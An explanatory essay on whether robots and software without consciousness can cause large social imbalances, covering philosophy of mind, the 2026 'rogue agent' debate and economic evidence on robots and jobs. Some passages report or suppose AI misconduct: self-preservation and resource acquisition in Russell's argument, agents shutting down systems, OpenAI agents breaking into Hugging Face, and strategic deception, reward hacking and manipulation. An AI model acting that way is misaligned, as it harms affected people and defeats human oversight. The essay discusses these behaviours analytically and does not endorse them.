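# Can robots without consciousness cause large social imbalances just by following their programming?

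## What the claim says and how to test it

If someone sets the thermostat in a block of 300 flats to 12°C, the heating stays off on a January night until the rooms fall to that temperature. Several hundred people are then cold even though the thermostat is working correctly.

The claim is that robots without consciousness can cause large social imbalances just by following their programming, because fixed behaviour, repeated often enough and in enough places, is sufficient to upset an economy or the routines of daily life. Stories about dangerous robots, by contrast, are usually about what the robots want. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) recounts that Karel Čapek took the word "robot" from a Czech term for forced labour for his 1920 play *R.U.R.*, in which the robots end up rebelling. The usual reply to the claim is that the harm comes from the people who design,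 deploy and supervise the machines, so no machine ever causes it alone. The two sides can easily misunderstand each other, because "consciousness", "robot", "imbalance" and especially "alone" each have more than one meaning.

### Consciousness and intent

For this claim, a robot is conscious if it has experiences, meaning there is something it is like to be that robot, in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase. Philosophers call this phenomenal consciousness. They distinguish it from access consciousness, Ned Block's term for having information that the whole system can use to reason, report and act. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing AI systems for consciousness, says that some of them may already have a degree of access consciousness and treats whether they also feel anything as a separate question. A machine that monitors its own battery and reports the level has,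 at most, a degree of access consciousness.

Nobody can currently prove that a given machine lacks experience. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) reports no consensus on what consciousness depends on, which leaves a great deal of uncertainty about whether AI has it. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) explains that theories even posit contradictory markers, so a system can be conscious according to one theory and unconscious according to another. Some software might be conscious if the right kind of computation is enough, but if consciousness arises from non-computational features of living organisms, no current AI system is conscious.

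The claim assumes that the machine has no conscious experience, and the question is how much harm it could still cause. We can study this without settling whether machines are conscious. The assumption is hardly controversial for a device that compares two numbers and opens a switch.

Intent means aiming at an outcome. Philosophers dispute whether aiming requires consciousness, and people also disagree about whether a machine needs a mind to be dangerous. One can ask where the aims in a given situation lie without settling either dispute. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which explain what counts as AI under the EU's AI Act, separate a system's objectives from its intended purpose. Objectives are internal to the system, such as a quantity it optimises or a goal that an observer can deduce from its behaviour. The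 intended purpose is external and consists of the use the provider has in mind. The Commission's example is an office assistant whose objective is to answer questions about a set of documents accurately, while its purpose is to help one department of a company with its work.

Social damage may figure in neither. In the block of flats the thermostat's objective is 12°C and the landlord's purpose is to keep tenants warm at a reasonable cost. Nobody aims at cold tenants. (Having an objective in the Commission's sense is no sign of a mind, either, since on a loose reading even a thermostat has one.)

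### Robots, and software without a body

A robot is a machine that senses and acts in the physical world under program control. Nyholm et al. note in *Social Robots and Society* (2023) that many researchers are reluctant to be more precise, partly because common definitions include things like smartphones that do not seem to be robots. Engineers have a narrower definition from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021) defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism" with a degree of autonomy that moves about, handles things or positions them. Autonomy here is the ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention. A thermostat senses and acts, but it does not meet ISO's definition because it neither moves about nor handles anything. A robot vacuum cleaner does, and because it finds its way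 around furniture with very little artificial intelligence, Nyholm et al. use it to show that robots and AI are different categories.

ISO's definition of a robot covers industrial robots, which are reprogrammable manipulators for automation in industry, and service robots, whose tasks include transporting people. It therefore includes robotaxis as well as the single-purpose factory units that spray-paint cars or assemble circuit boards. These factory units still make up most of the robots in use. Rachman and colleagues put the number of industrial robots in use at around 5 million.

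Of the cases relevant to the claim, only the factory robots and robotaxis are robots in this strict sense. Automated trading, pricing software, Australia's automated welfare debts, simulated societies and a worldwide software outage all involve software that acts only on data. "Machine" covers both robots and software. The software cases are relevant because the proposed mechanism, a fixed rule applied repeatedly, does not require a body, and because a robot's controller is partly software.

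Evidence from software applies to robots only in part, though, because copying a program costs almost nothing and the copy runs at once, while every additional robot has to be manufactured. A fast, widespread software failure is evidence about what a shared controller could do to an existing fleet of robots, but much weaker evidence about robots in small numbers.

### Following a program

Pre-programmed behaviour is fixed by rules or settings that people wrote before the machine went into use. One of the Commission's examples is a database query that finds every customer who bought a certain product last month. Learned behaviour is acquired from data or by trial and error, without anyone writing it out as rules. A spam filter learns patterns from emails that people have labelled as spam or not spam. A robot arm can learn to grasp objects by trying, guided by a reward signal that distinguishes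 better attempts from worse ones.

The database query is literally "just following its programming". The robot arm is doing so only in a looser sense, because people wrote the learning procedure and the reward, but the arm learned the grasp in training. When a written rule causes a problem, an investigator can often point to the line responsible. There may be no such line for learned behaviour, and the designers may not have foreseen it.

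Written rules and learned behaviour are not always easy to separate. Self-driving cars use AI to predict what other road users will do, and engineers can surround that AI with fixed instructions. A system may also learn during development and then stop, so that its behaviour no longer changes in use even though nobody wrote it as rules. The legal definition of AI doesn't follow the same division. In its non-binding guidelines on the EU's AI Act, the European Commission counts some expert systems as AI, although they reason from knowledge that human experts encoded and do not learn from data. It excludes systems that run only on fixed, human-programmed rules without any such inference. The machines that fit the claim most exactly may therefore not be AI under the Act, though the EU's Court of Justice has the final say.

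Reliability does not protect against a wrong instruction. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day still makes 100 mistakes a day. A perfectly reliable robot with a wrong instruction would make the wrong movement all 10,000 times.

### Two readings of "alone"

Suppose a tenant complains that the thermostat made 300 households cold all by itself. She could mean two quite different things.

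She could mean that the machine needed no mind to do it (the mindless reading). This is true because the thermostat compares a temperature with a number and opens or closes a circuit, and the flats would be no colder if it also had feelings.

Or she could mean that no human decision contributed. This unaided reading is false. The caretaker meant to type 21 but typed 12. The landlord had put every flat on a single control that tenants could not override, and had assigned nobody to check temperatures at the weekend. If either of them had acted differently, fewer tenants would have been cold, or they would have been cold for less time.

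So the mindless reading can be true of an event even when the unaided reading is false, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. We can establish that a trading program has no experiences without learning who set its limits, and a manager's signature on the order to switch it on does not make the program conscious.

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) presents a draft format for reporting harm from AI, developed by the OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an intergovernmental body). The person filling in the report must state how the system relates to the incident. The options include direct cause, contributing factor, overreliance and intentional misuse, and human error, and the person may select several. A report can therefore correctly list both "direct cause" and "human error" for the same event.

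A high degree of autonomy does not make the unaided reading true. The same format's top level of autonomy, "human-out-of-the-loop", describes how a machine runs once it is in use. Deployment comes first, when people decide to use the machine in a particular place, at a particular scale and with particular safeguards. There is also, or should be, human oversight, meaning arrangements that let people check, correct or stop the machine. In ISO's vocabulary, a task programmer prepares the instructions for a particular job, and an operator starts, monitors and stops the robot. In ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), the draft of a new edition, the operator also changes parameters and programs, and only the manufacturer can alter the underlying control program after installation. These definitions do not establish that anyone carried out the roles in a particular case.

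Taken strictly, the unaided reading fails for anything manufactured, since somebody built it, and no evidence could count in its favour. A narrower version worth testing depends on whether particular people, with what they could have known at the time, had choices that would have prevented the harm or kept it small. If the only human contribution anyone can find is that somebody built the machine, then "people did it" explains very little. In the thermostat case, people contributed much more, because a mistyped number and a decision to wire 300 flats together account for nearly all the damage.

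### What counts as large

A social imbalance is a large shift in who has income, work, money, safety or access to services, or a breakdown of services that many people rely on. Some people may gain from such a shift. For example, if a million euros moves from wages to profit, the same total is distributed differently.

The closest official concept is an "AI disaster", which Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, define as a serious incident that disrupts the functioning of a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope with its own resources. This is narrower than the claim because it starts from harm such as injury, disrupted infrastructure, violated rights or damaged property, so a lawful and orderly loss of jobs fits only loosely. But two features of the scheme apply well to the claim. An incident can follow from the "development, use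 or malfunction" of a system, so a machine that works exactly as specified can still lead to one. Small incidents can also accumulate into a serious one.

Perset and Aranda set no numerical threshold, because how serious an incident is depends heavily on context, and each jurisdiction may define it differently. They offer a set of dimensions instead, and four measures cover most of what "large" could mean: how many people an event affects, how much money is involved, how long the effects last and whether anyone can undo them. The OECD's *Name it to tame it*, a short guide to the same definitions, lists financial loss and the number of people affected among the quantifiable aspects of harm, and reputational harm among those that may be harder to quantify.

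An imbalance can be large on one measure and small on another. Taking €10 each from 5 million people and taking €50,000 each from 1,000 people both come to €50 million, but most of the 5 million might never notice, while many of the 1,000 could lose their homes. Duration also needs care, because the effects can outlast the machine's part in them. For example, a person may spend years disputing a wrong bill that a machine printed in a second.

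Reversibility matters to how officials classify an event. For infrastructure, Perset and Aranda's definition of a serious incident requires a disruption that is both serious and irreversible. An outage that ended within days would not meet that requirement, however many people it affected, though it could still qualify if it seriously harmed health or property. Reporting all four measures therefore seems better than combining them into a single verdict of "large" or "small".

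### Four questions for every case

The claim is that robots without consciousness can cause large social imbalances, so one well-documented case would be enough to establish it on a given reading. Such cases are poor evidence of how often this happens, because investigators write reports about machines that went wrong and rarely about those that ran for years without trouble. The same four questions apply to each case.

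1. What rule did the machine follow? The answer should be specific enough to predict what the machine would do with a given input, and it should separate written rules from learned behaviour. It should also establish whether the machine did what its instructions specified or broke down.
2. How did the effect grow, and how large and lasting was it? Sheer repetition is one route. Another is a feedback loop, a process whose output returns as its input, so that a small change can grow. A third is common-mode failure, in which many machines fail at once because they share the same software, settings or supplier. It helps to ask as well what a human clerk with the same bad instruction would have done, since the difference is what automation added.
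3. Which human decisions did the effect depend on? These include the design, the deployment, the oversight and any warnings that people ignored. A decision counts for more if a realistic alternative would have made the harm much smaller.
4. What stopped or reversed it? The OECD's format lists ceasing and remediation as separate actions, and they can be far apart in time. In the block of flats, somebody types 21 and the radiators are warm within hours. If a pipe froze and burst in the meantime, the new setting does nothing for the flat below.

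## Whether a machine needs a mind to be dangerous

Hardly anyone would say the thermostat needed feelings to leave 300 households cold. Machines that plan, hold conversations or win at chess are more controversial. Some people think such a machine could threaten us only if it had motives, and could have motives only if it were conscious. If they are right, mindless machines may be much less dangerous than the claim suggests.

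### Searle's argument

John Searle, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, defended this view in *What Your Computer Can't Know*, a review in The New York Review of Books of 9 October 2014. One of the two books he reviewed was *Superintelligence*, in which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would happen if machines came to far outperform people at intellectual work. Searle did not think that such machines "rising up and killing us, all by themselves" was a real danger. His reasoning is roughly this:

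1. Computers are not conscious, however well they perform.
2. Beliefs, desires and motives are real only in something conscious.
3. So computers have no beliefs, desires or motives of their own.
4. To rise up against us by themselves, computers would have to act on motives of their own.
5. So computers will not rise up against us by themselves.

Searle held that consciousness is a biological phenomenon that depends on brain processes, and he was strict about what follows from lacking it. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did not literally play chess in his view. A player has to be conscious of playing, he wrote in a passage that MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* quotes at length, and Deep Blue was not conscious of anything. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from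 advanced AI.)

Searle also conceded, in a passage reproduced in Bill Hibbard's *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (2014), that appropriate behaviour without consciousness is enough for many purposes. If a computer can fly aircraft, drive cars and win at chess, it doesn't matter whether it is conscious. But consciousness does matter when the worry is malice, he said, because a malicious motive has to be real.

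The argument is about uprisings and does not cover harm from fixed rules. Searle more or less said so himself. He found it easy to imagine a conscious person programming robots to kill every human they could recognise, and he did not think the robots would need minds to do it. Nothing in the argument suggests that the robots would do less damage if their programmer were careless rather than malicious. The concession that a computer can drive a car without consciousness supports the same conclusion, since that computer could also cause a crash.

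Like "alone", Searle's phrase "all by themselves" can mean either without a mind or without human help. His killer robots have no minds, but they did have human help, because a person programmed them. Searle denied that machines might act on purposes they had formed themselves.

### Danger without malice

Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, does not dispute that computers lack motives, but he calls this irrelevant because the danger lies in what a machine does. Computers that drive cars already pose risks, which is why Google worked so hard to make its self-driving cars safe, and computers that ran the world economy would pose far greater ones. His other examples include machines that modify the people whose approval they are supposed to earn, and people who grow careless about the risks because they are using machines to compete with one another. Hibbard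 could accept every step of Searle's argument, but he rejects the background assumption that a malicious uprising is the danger worth worrying about.

Hibbard is a little unfair to Searle on one point. Searle wrote that inner mental processes matter and external behaviour does not, and Hibbard replies that Searle has this backwards. But Searle was discussing building an artificial brain, and something could well behave like a brain without being one. Hibbard is right, though, that behaviour is what counts when the question is who gets hurt.

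MIRI goes further and disputes that an uprising requires motives. Its post responds to both Searle and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had argued that AI would be a tool and not a threat because engineers are far from being able to build machines human-like enough to be malevolent. According to MIRI, both men were picturing a machine that develops resentment or greed and then rebels. Bostrom's scenario begins with a machine that gets steadily better at planning (generating sequences of actions and ranking them) and at working out how the world behaves. Its developers have commercial reasons to make it more powerful and general, and people find it increasingly hard to inspect. It keeps carrying out the actions its planner ranks highest, and eventually some of those actions involve treating people as resources or competition. Bostrom had said in the book that his definition of superintelligence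 took no position on consciousness, and that his concerns didn't depend on whether such a machine had "true intentionality", meaning thoughts that are really about something.

This is awkward for Searle. If "rising up" means a rebellion with real motives, an uprising requires motives by definition, but Bostrom was not predicting that kind of rebellion. If it means that machines take control of resources and push people aside, Searle needs a further argument that only something with motives could do that, and he gives none in his remarks about consciousness.

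According to MIRI, Bostrom's argument does assume that faulty code can have real-world consequences, that programmers could build something like Deep Blue for the physical world in general, and that such a machine could still work if its code differed from what they intended. One can reasonably doubt that anybody will build such a machine. But the claim that fixed rules can cause harm requires little more than the first assumption, which MIRI illustrates with the 2012 failure of automated trading at the firm Knight Capital.

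In a reply to Brooks and others, which MIRI quotes, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell explained how a machine could do serious damage without malice. He was concerned about the quality of a machine's decisions, not "spooky emergent consciousness". By quality he meant how well the machine's actions are expected to score against an objective, which a human designer presumably specified. The designer may have left out something important. Russell says that if a machine is optimising over n variables and the objective depends on only k of them, it will often set the other n − k to extreme values, and those may include whatever the designer left out.

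Suppose the landlord replaces the thermostat with a program that can set each flat anywhere from 5°C to 25°C, and its only objective is to minimize the fuel bill, regardless of the tenants' comfort. Every degree lower saves fuel, so the program sets all 300 flats to 5°C. If the landlord adds a minimum of 18°C, it sets every flat to exactly 18°C, including the one with a newborn baby. The settings go to the extreme because the heat that keeps tenants comfortable also uses fuel. If a variable had no effect on the bill, the objective would not favor any particular value for it, which is presumably why Russell says "often".

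Russell also expects any sufficiently capable system to protect its own existence and acquire resources, because both help it to complete its task. This does not apply to simple machines such as a thermostat, which does nothing to prevent the caretaker from raising its setting from 12°C to 21°C.

In *Program good ethics into artificial intelligence*, a 2016 column in *Nature*, the cognitive scientist Jim Davies argued that keeping consciousness out of a machine would not make it safe. He gave the example of viruses, which are obviously dangerous even though they have neither consciousness nor intelligence and, some would argue, are not even alive. Davies did not claim to know whether a computer could be conscious. He allowed that general AI might be impossible without consciousness, and said that we know too little about what consciousness does to be sure. He also pointed out that Bill Gates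 and Stephen Hawking, whose warnings had led to headlines about self-aware machines, never mentioned consciousness, and that journalists were almost always the ones who brought it up.

Viruses show that something can cause harm without a mind, but they are a weaker model for robots. Infected cells make more copies of a virus, whereas every additional robot exists because somebody ordered one. A fleet of badly programmed robots therefore requires a human decision, which epidemics do not need to begin.

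### Goals without experience

All of these replies apply words like "objective" and "prefer" to machines that may have no conscious experience. Searle would say that we design computers to behave as if they had a psychology, and that these words describe nothing real.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett disagreed. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987) he distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use its physical make-up and the laws of nature. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as its maker intended, so we can expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time without examining its insides. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it should believe given its situation and what it should want given its purpose, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. A grandmaster facing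 Deep Blue could not calculate its next move from its circuits, but could assume that it "wanted" to win and "knew" that its queen was under attack, and so expect it to respond to the threat.

Dennett thought that there was no further fact about whether a system really has beliefs and desires. If the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail, it has them. This amounts to rejecting Searle's premise that motives are real only in something conscious. (For a thermostat the intentional stance adds very little, because the design stance already tells us what it will do.)

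In an exchange of letters with Luciano Floridi in The New York Review of Books, Searle argued that the information in a conscious mind is there whatever anybody else thinks, while the information in a book, a computer or a temperature gauge counts as information only relative to conscious people. Even if he is right and the same is true of a machine's goals, the harm is just as real. Money also exists only because people treat it as money, as Searle himself argued elsewhere, yet a family who lose their savings are still poor. MIRI gives the example of somebody trapped on a life-size chessboard with Deep Blue steering a robotic knight that could crush them. That person would care about which outcomes the program tends to bring about and how good it is at doing so, not whether it technically counts as a chess player.

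In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders define agency without reference to minds. An agent must be interactive (it and its environment act on each other), autonomous (it can change its own state without an outside prompt) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which its state changes, for example by learning). Whether something qualifies depends on which features an observer takes into account. For example, a machine that learns to play noughts and crosses seems adaptable to someone who sees only its games, but not to someone who can read its learning procedure and see that it is still following the same rules. Floridi and Sanders think such an agent can be a source of moral good or evil, and that people can hold it accountable by correcting, isolating or deleting it, even though it has no mental states and bears no responsibility.

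A machine that only follows written rules fails the adaptability test once we look at those rules. It isn't an agent in this sense, but it can still leave people without heat.

In his letter, Floridi agreed with Searle that digital systems cannot think or know, but wrote that the pressing problem was what our environments enable them to achieve anyway. Ordinary devices that are "no cleverer than a toaster" outperform us at more and more tasks, largely because we have adapted the world to them. For machines that follow fixed rules, this may be the most useful remark in the exchange. The thermostat had power over 300 flats because of the wiring and because tenants could not override it, and a cleverer thermostat would have had no more power.

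Engineers say similar things about AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with other software. In The New Indian Express article *Rogue AI more about man than machine*, Karthik Vaidhyanathan, a software engineering researcher in Hyderabad, gives the example of an AI told to cut a company's computing costs. If its permissions weren't properly restricted, it might identify shutting down certain systems as an efficient solution. K. Ramarao Kanneganti, chief technology officer of Aganitha AI, told the newspaper that the crucial distinction is between giving an agent information and giving it authority. A program that only drafts emails may be no more conscious than one that sends them, and may make as many mistakes, but a person can correct its drafts before they are sent.

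### Whether consciousness would change the risk

Consciousness could affect how dangerous a machine is, even if a machine can cause harm without it. Davies suggested that consciousness might make machines safer. People often hold back from hurting others because of affective empathy, which means feeling the emotions they see in someone else. A conscious AI might therefore care more about us than an unconscious one.

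Davies offered this only as a possibility, and his evidence came from humans, who are conscious and often cruel. MIRI makes the related point that we can predict what a bear is likely to do without knowing whether it is conscious. But a machine without experience does lack this restraint. If the caretaker had walked through the cold building on Saturday, he would probably have felt sorry for the tenants and turned the heating up, whereas the thermostat could register 13°C in every flat and still not do so.

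Erik Hoel (2026), in *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*, argues the opposite, that AI would be safer if we could prove it was not conscious. He calls systems "qualiaphobic" if engineers have designed them to fit theories of consciousness as poorly as possible. People widely regard consciousness as the basis of moral status, so an AI with good grounds for believing itself non-conscious would also have grounds for thinking that its own welfare does not count. It would then have no self-centred reason to resist being changed or shut down, and it could not use its own welfare to justify acquiring power. Nor could it conclude that it was a "utility monster", a being whose wellbeing matters so much that everyone else ought to make way for it. Hoel adds that people could test such systems, reset their memories and retire them with fewer ethical worries.

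Much of this depends on what the machine believes, and on its being disposed to act on moral reasons in the first place. An AI that had no experience but was convinced that it did would be no safer in the ways that Hoel describes. Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, has the same worry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Can AI bots become conscious?* (2026). He wrote that controlling something that believes it may be conscious "may well be impossible". (He was criticising Anthropic, an AI company that Microsoft both competes with and buys from.)

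Hoel's argument is also weaker against the self-protection that Russell described. Russell's machine avoids shutdown because it cannot finish its task once switched off, and it need not value its own existence. Proving that it was not conscious would remove one justification for resisting shutdown, but not this one. Hoel makes a similar point when he allows that a non-conscious AI might still resist shutdown for unselfish reasons, such as the greater good.

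He admits more generally that alignment, or getting AI to pursue what people want, would remain a problem. A system that improves itself might learn to deceive people without being caught. Its capabilities might outrun even basic alignment methods through reward hacking, or scoring well on the training measure without doing what the designers wanted. Current training methods might have unpredictable effects on more intelligent systems. People could also still use AI in extremely dangerous ways.

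Hoel's proposal needs a reference point, a system with as little potential for consciousness as possible, and a prime example is the lookup table. It reads an input, finds the matching entry and returns the stored output in a single if-then step. It has almost none of the internal structure or activity on which some theories base consciousness. Only theories based purely on behaviour could count it as conscious, and Hoel thinks the problems with those theories may be insurmountable. A lookup table is also about as pure a case of following a program as there is, and a simple thermostat is close to being a lookup table. The machines nearest to Hoel's reference point are therefore the ones the claim is about, and they have no beliefs about their own consciousness that might improve their behaviour.

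More sophisticated AI may lack experience too. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Anil Seth (2026) argues that consciousness is more likely a property of life than of computation. In *Don't mistake chatbot intelligence for consciousness*, Susan Schneider finds no compelling evidence that today's familiar chatbots are conscious, and thinks that even a superintelligence could be "experientially empty". If they are right, these systems already do harm without being conscious. Hoel would reply that the benefits he expects depend on proof, which nobody has.

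### The 2026 dispute over "rogue" agents

On 6 January 2026 the *Guardian* printed a letter from Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, who argued that design and governance determine how AI systems behave. Readers replied on 13 January in The Guardian's *The Governance of AI Matters More Than Its 'Personhood'* (2026). They also put governance first, but stressed that AI systems deceive strategically and act more and more independently in the economy. One suggestion was a framework of rights and accountability, which might make dealings between people and AI less adversarial and so reduce the incentive to mislead.

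In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026) make a similar case about future systems with human-level abilities. They argue that such systems will, by default, pursue goals that humans do not want, which will put the two in strategic competition and could lead to catastrophic violence. They propose giving AI systems rights in order to protect humans. The threat they describe comes from goals and long-term plans, so it does not depend on whether the systems feel anything. Hoel, by contrast, expects that granting AI rights on the basis of personhood would rapidly disempower humans.

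In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that makes tools for machine learning. The agents had learned their behaviour in training rather than being pre-programmed with it. Many news reports about agents that year said that they had "gone rogue". Situational Intelligence's August essay *Debates over AI consciousness are a trap* (2026) objects that such rhetoric presents AI agents as awake, aware and angry at their creators. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* (2026) advises journalists on how to avoid it. Fortune (2026) calls the language convenient for the companies, and the investor Roger McNamee, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, says that they are trying to evade accountability.

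*The 'War Games' Problem* (Homeland Security Newswire, 2026), by a scholar of technology law and ethics, gives a more mechanical explanation. It argues that agents pursue a fixed objective rather than going rogue, and that if nobody specifies limits on what they may do, we should not be surprised when they try every option. It adds that computer scientists have recognised the problem for decades, so it is misleading to suggest that the companies could do little about it.

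This seems right about minds, but a system with a fixed objective can still change its behaviour. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* describes an AI that learns to put human approval ahead of being truthful or helpful and becomes very good at manipulation, "not through conscious choice, but through optimization toward the wrong metric". Nobody wrote the manipulation as a rule. If the system keeps learning after deployment, it may also behave differently from the version people tested. A thermostat set to 12°C will do the same thing every January night, so its limits are much easier to specify in advance.

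Ravetz, Zumbrunn and Ramirez, in *Is AI becoming feral?*, suggest the word "feral" instead. It describes something that was originally tame and then slipped out of control, like the imported goats that destroyed the vegetation of islands, and it doesn't imply anger. One of their examples is the printing press, which nobody supposes had a mind. Its early users could neither predict nor contain its consequences, including its part in the Reformation. Ravetz, Zumbrunn and Ramirez also warn that trying to control a feral system can make it more dangerous, a less reassuring view than the law scholar's.

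In *The Dangerous Politics of AI Consciousness*, Naaman and Pasquale (2026) doubt that science will ever settle whether AI has experiences. Researchers can devise better tests of what AI does, but someone will still have to interpret whether the results amount to consciousness, and others will contest that interpretation. Naaman and Pasquale see the current concern about AI consciousness as a proxy for a larger argument over moral and legal protection for AI. If they are right, regulators who wait for an answer about consciousness before limiting what AI agents may do will wait indefinitely.

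## Factory robots and local jobs

An industrial robot can put people out of a job by working correctly, whereas the thermostat left people cold because somebody had typed the wrong number. A typical industrial robot welds the same seams on car after car, along a path that a technician programmed, and its owner hopes it will do so for years without a fault.

The best-known estimate of that harm comes from *Robots and Jobs* (2020), by the economists Daron Acemoglu of MIT and Pascual Restrepo of Boston University. They studied the United States from 1990 onwards, using the definition of an industrial robot from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body. This definition excludes cranes and textile looms because they have a single purpose or need an operator.

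### How a robot can cost jobs or create them

Acemoglu and Restrepo treat production as a set of tasks. A car plant has to press, weld, paint and fit parts in fixed proportions, because every car needs each of these steps. Robots can do some of these tasks, and only people can do the rest. An advance in robotics lets robots do a few more of them.

The firm then compares costs. In the model, the saving from a robot is

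π = 1 − (cost of a unit of work by robot ÷ cost of the same work by a person)

and the firm automates the task only if π is above zero. If a worker costs €200 a day and a robot does the same work for €140, π is 0.3, or 30%. That is also the value Acemoglu and Restrepo assume for the US.

Suppose a plant has 100 tasks of equal size. Robots do 20 of them, and 80 workers do one each. If the owner automates another 8 tasks, the plant needs only 72 workers to produce the same output, a fall of 10%. This is the displacement effect. In the model's notation it is dθ/(1 − θ), where θ is the share of tasks that robots already do and dθ is the share newly automated. Here that is 0.08/0.80.

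A productivity effect works in the other direction. The plant saves €60 a day on each of the 8 tasks, or €480 a day. It can therefore cut its prices and sell more cars, and every extra car needs people for the other 72 tasks. Customers who pay less for a car also have more to spend on other things, which creates work in other industries. To employ 80 people again, the plant would have to make about 11% more cars.

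If the robot costs €190 a day instead of €140, the owner still buys it and 8 workers still lose their tasks, but the saving is only €80 a day, so there is much less extra demand to make up for the loss. The worst robot for workers is therefore one that is only just good enough to be worth buying, because a much better robot would displace the same number of people but also make other things cheaper.

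Firms may also create new tasks for people, such as programming and maintaining the robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo discuss these tasks at length in other work but leave them out of the 2020 model. They note that such effects may emerge slowly, and the new tasks may not appear in the town that lost the old ones.

We can't determine from theory alone whether employment falls. The theory does predict that robots affect wages and employment differently from other investment. A bigger building or a more efficient furnace takes no tasks away from workers, so in the model it always raises wages and employment.

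### One more robot per thousand US workers

The US gained about one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007. Acemoglu and Restrepo compared the 722 commuting zones of the continental US over this period. A commuting zone is an area where most people both live and work. They took robot numbers from the International Federation of Robotics' yearly surveys of suppliers, and employment and wages mainly from the census and a similar official survey.

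Nobody had counted the robots in each area, so Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated exposure from the mix of local industries. If car makers add 50 robots per thousand of their own workers, an area where 10% of workers make cars gets 5 robots per thousand workers from that industry, and an area where 1% do gets 0.5. They added up figures like these for 19 industries, after allowing for growth in each industry's output.

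A simple comparison between exposed and unexposed areas could mislead, because firms buy robots for reasons that themselves affect jobs. A car maker might automate because its union has won higher wages, or put off automating because Detroit is in recession. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore used the number of robots that the same industries had adopted in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, which were all ahead of the US in adopting them. A recession in Detroit is unlikely to affect whether an Italian factory buys robots, so trends in adoption shared by both continents should mostly reflect improvements in the robots.

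This method works only if nothing else hit the same industries in both Europe and the United States. The results hold when Acemoglu and Restrepo account for competition from China, an obvious candidate, as well as imports from Mexico, offshoring and the decline of routine work. The areas most exposed to robots did no worse than others between 1970 and 1990, before most of the robots were installed. As the model predicts, investment in computers and other equipment had no negative effect on jobs or wages.

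"Robots and Jobs: Evidence from US Labor Markets" found that adding one robot per thousand workers in an area, compared with other areas, lowered the share of the population with jobs by 0.39 percentage points (standard error 0.09) and hourly wages by 0.77% (standard error 0.15).

In an area with 1 million adults, of whom 600,000 work, one more robot per thousand workers means 600 robots. A fall of 0.39 percentage points in the share of adults with jobs is 3,900 jobs, or roughly six for each robot. A worker who would have earned $40,000 a year earns about $310 less.

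The local estimates compare areas with more robots to areas with fewer, so they can't be applied directly to the whole country. Areas with fewer robots also gain from robots elsewhere, because their residents can buy cheaper goods and own shares in the firms. When Acemoglu and Restrepo used their model to include these gains, the estimated loss was smaller.

| One more robot per thousand workers | Local estimate (one area relative to others) | National estimate (whole US) |
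|---|---|---|
| Share of adults in work | −0.39 points | −0.2 points |
| Hourly wages | −0.77% | −0.42% |
| Jobs lost per robot | about 6 | 3.3 |
| Jobs lost per million adults | 3,900 | 2,000 |

The local estimate deserves more trust than the national one, which depends on assumptions about how areas trade with each other, how much money robots save and how many people each robot replaces (three, in the tasks that robots do). Acemoglu and Restrepo advise more caution about the national estimate. An earlier version of their *Robots and Jobs*, circulated in 2017, gave ranges of 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points for employment and 0.25% to 0.5% for wages.

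An area can lose six jobs to a robot that does the work of three people because most of the losses are outside the factory. Laid-off workers spend less in local shops and put off building work, so shop assistants and builders lose their jobs and spend less too. This feedback loop fades with each round. Manufacturing accounts for a little over a third of the fall in employment, which would be about 1,400 of the 3,900 jobs in the example. The other 2,500 would be in businesses that may never have bought a robot.

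Men lost more jobs than women, and the losses among men were mostly in manufacturing. Wages fell most clearly for roughly the bottom third of earners. Acemoglu and Restrepo were surprised to find no gain even for people with a master's degree or doctorate.

The main weakness is that the evidence depends heavily on the car industry. Employment in that industry explains 67% of the variation in exposure to robots between areas, so something else that hurt car towns in those years could be mistaken for an effect of robots. When Acemoglu and Restrepo separated car industry robots from all others, they found an effect on employment of 0.46 points for the car industry and 0.37 points for other industries. The similarity is fairly reassuring, though the figure for other industries is less precise.

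Nationally, the imbalance was modest. The robots that arrived up to 2007 eliminated about 400,000 jobs, and the authors call the losses limited so far. Imports from China reduced local employment about two and a half times as much. In Robohub's *How many jobs do robots really replace*, Acemoglu called the negative effects "fairly major" but said that people can overstate them.

Local job losses could be severe. Parts of the Rust Belt, the old industrial region around the Great Lakes, gained 5 to 10 robots per thousand workers. If the effect grows in proportion to the number of robots, the local estimate implies that 5 robots per thousand workers would mean about 19,500 fewer jobs in an area with 1 million adults.

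The effect on local jobs and wages also lasted, and nobody could reverse it by changing one number. When Acemoglu and Restrepo extended the study period to 2014, the effect on local employment was about 40% smaller but the effect on wages was about 40% larger, possibly because some people found work again as local pay fell.

### Why Germany had a different result

In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found that robots had no effect on total employment in German local labour markets from 1994 to 2014, even though Germany had far more robots per worker than the US. Areas with more robots lost manufacturing jobs but gained about as many in business services.

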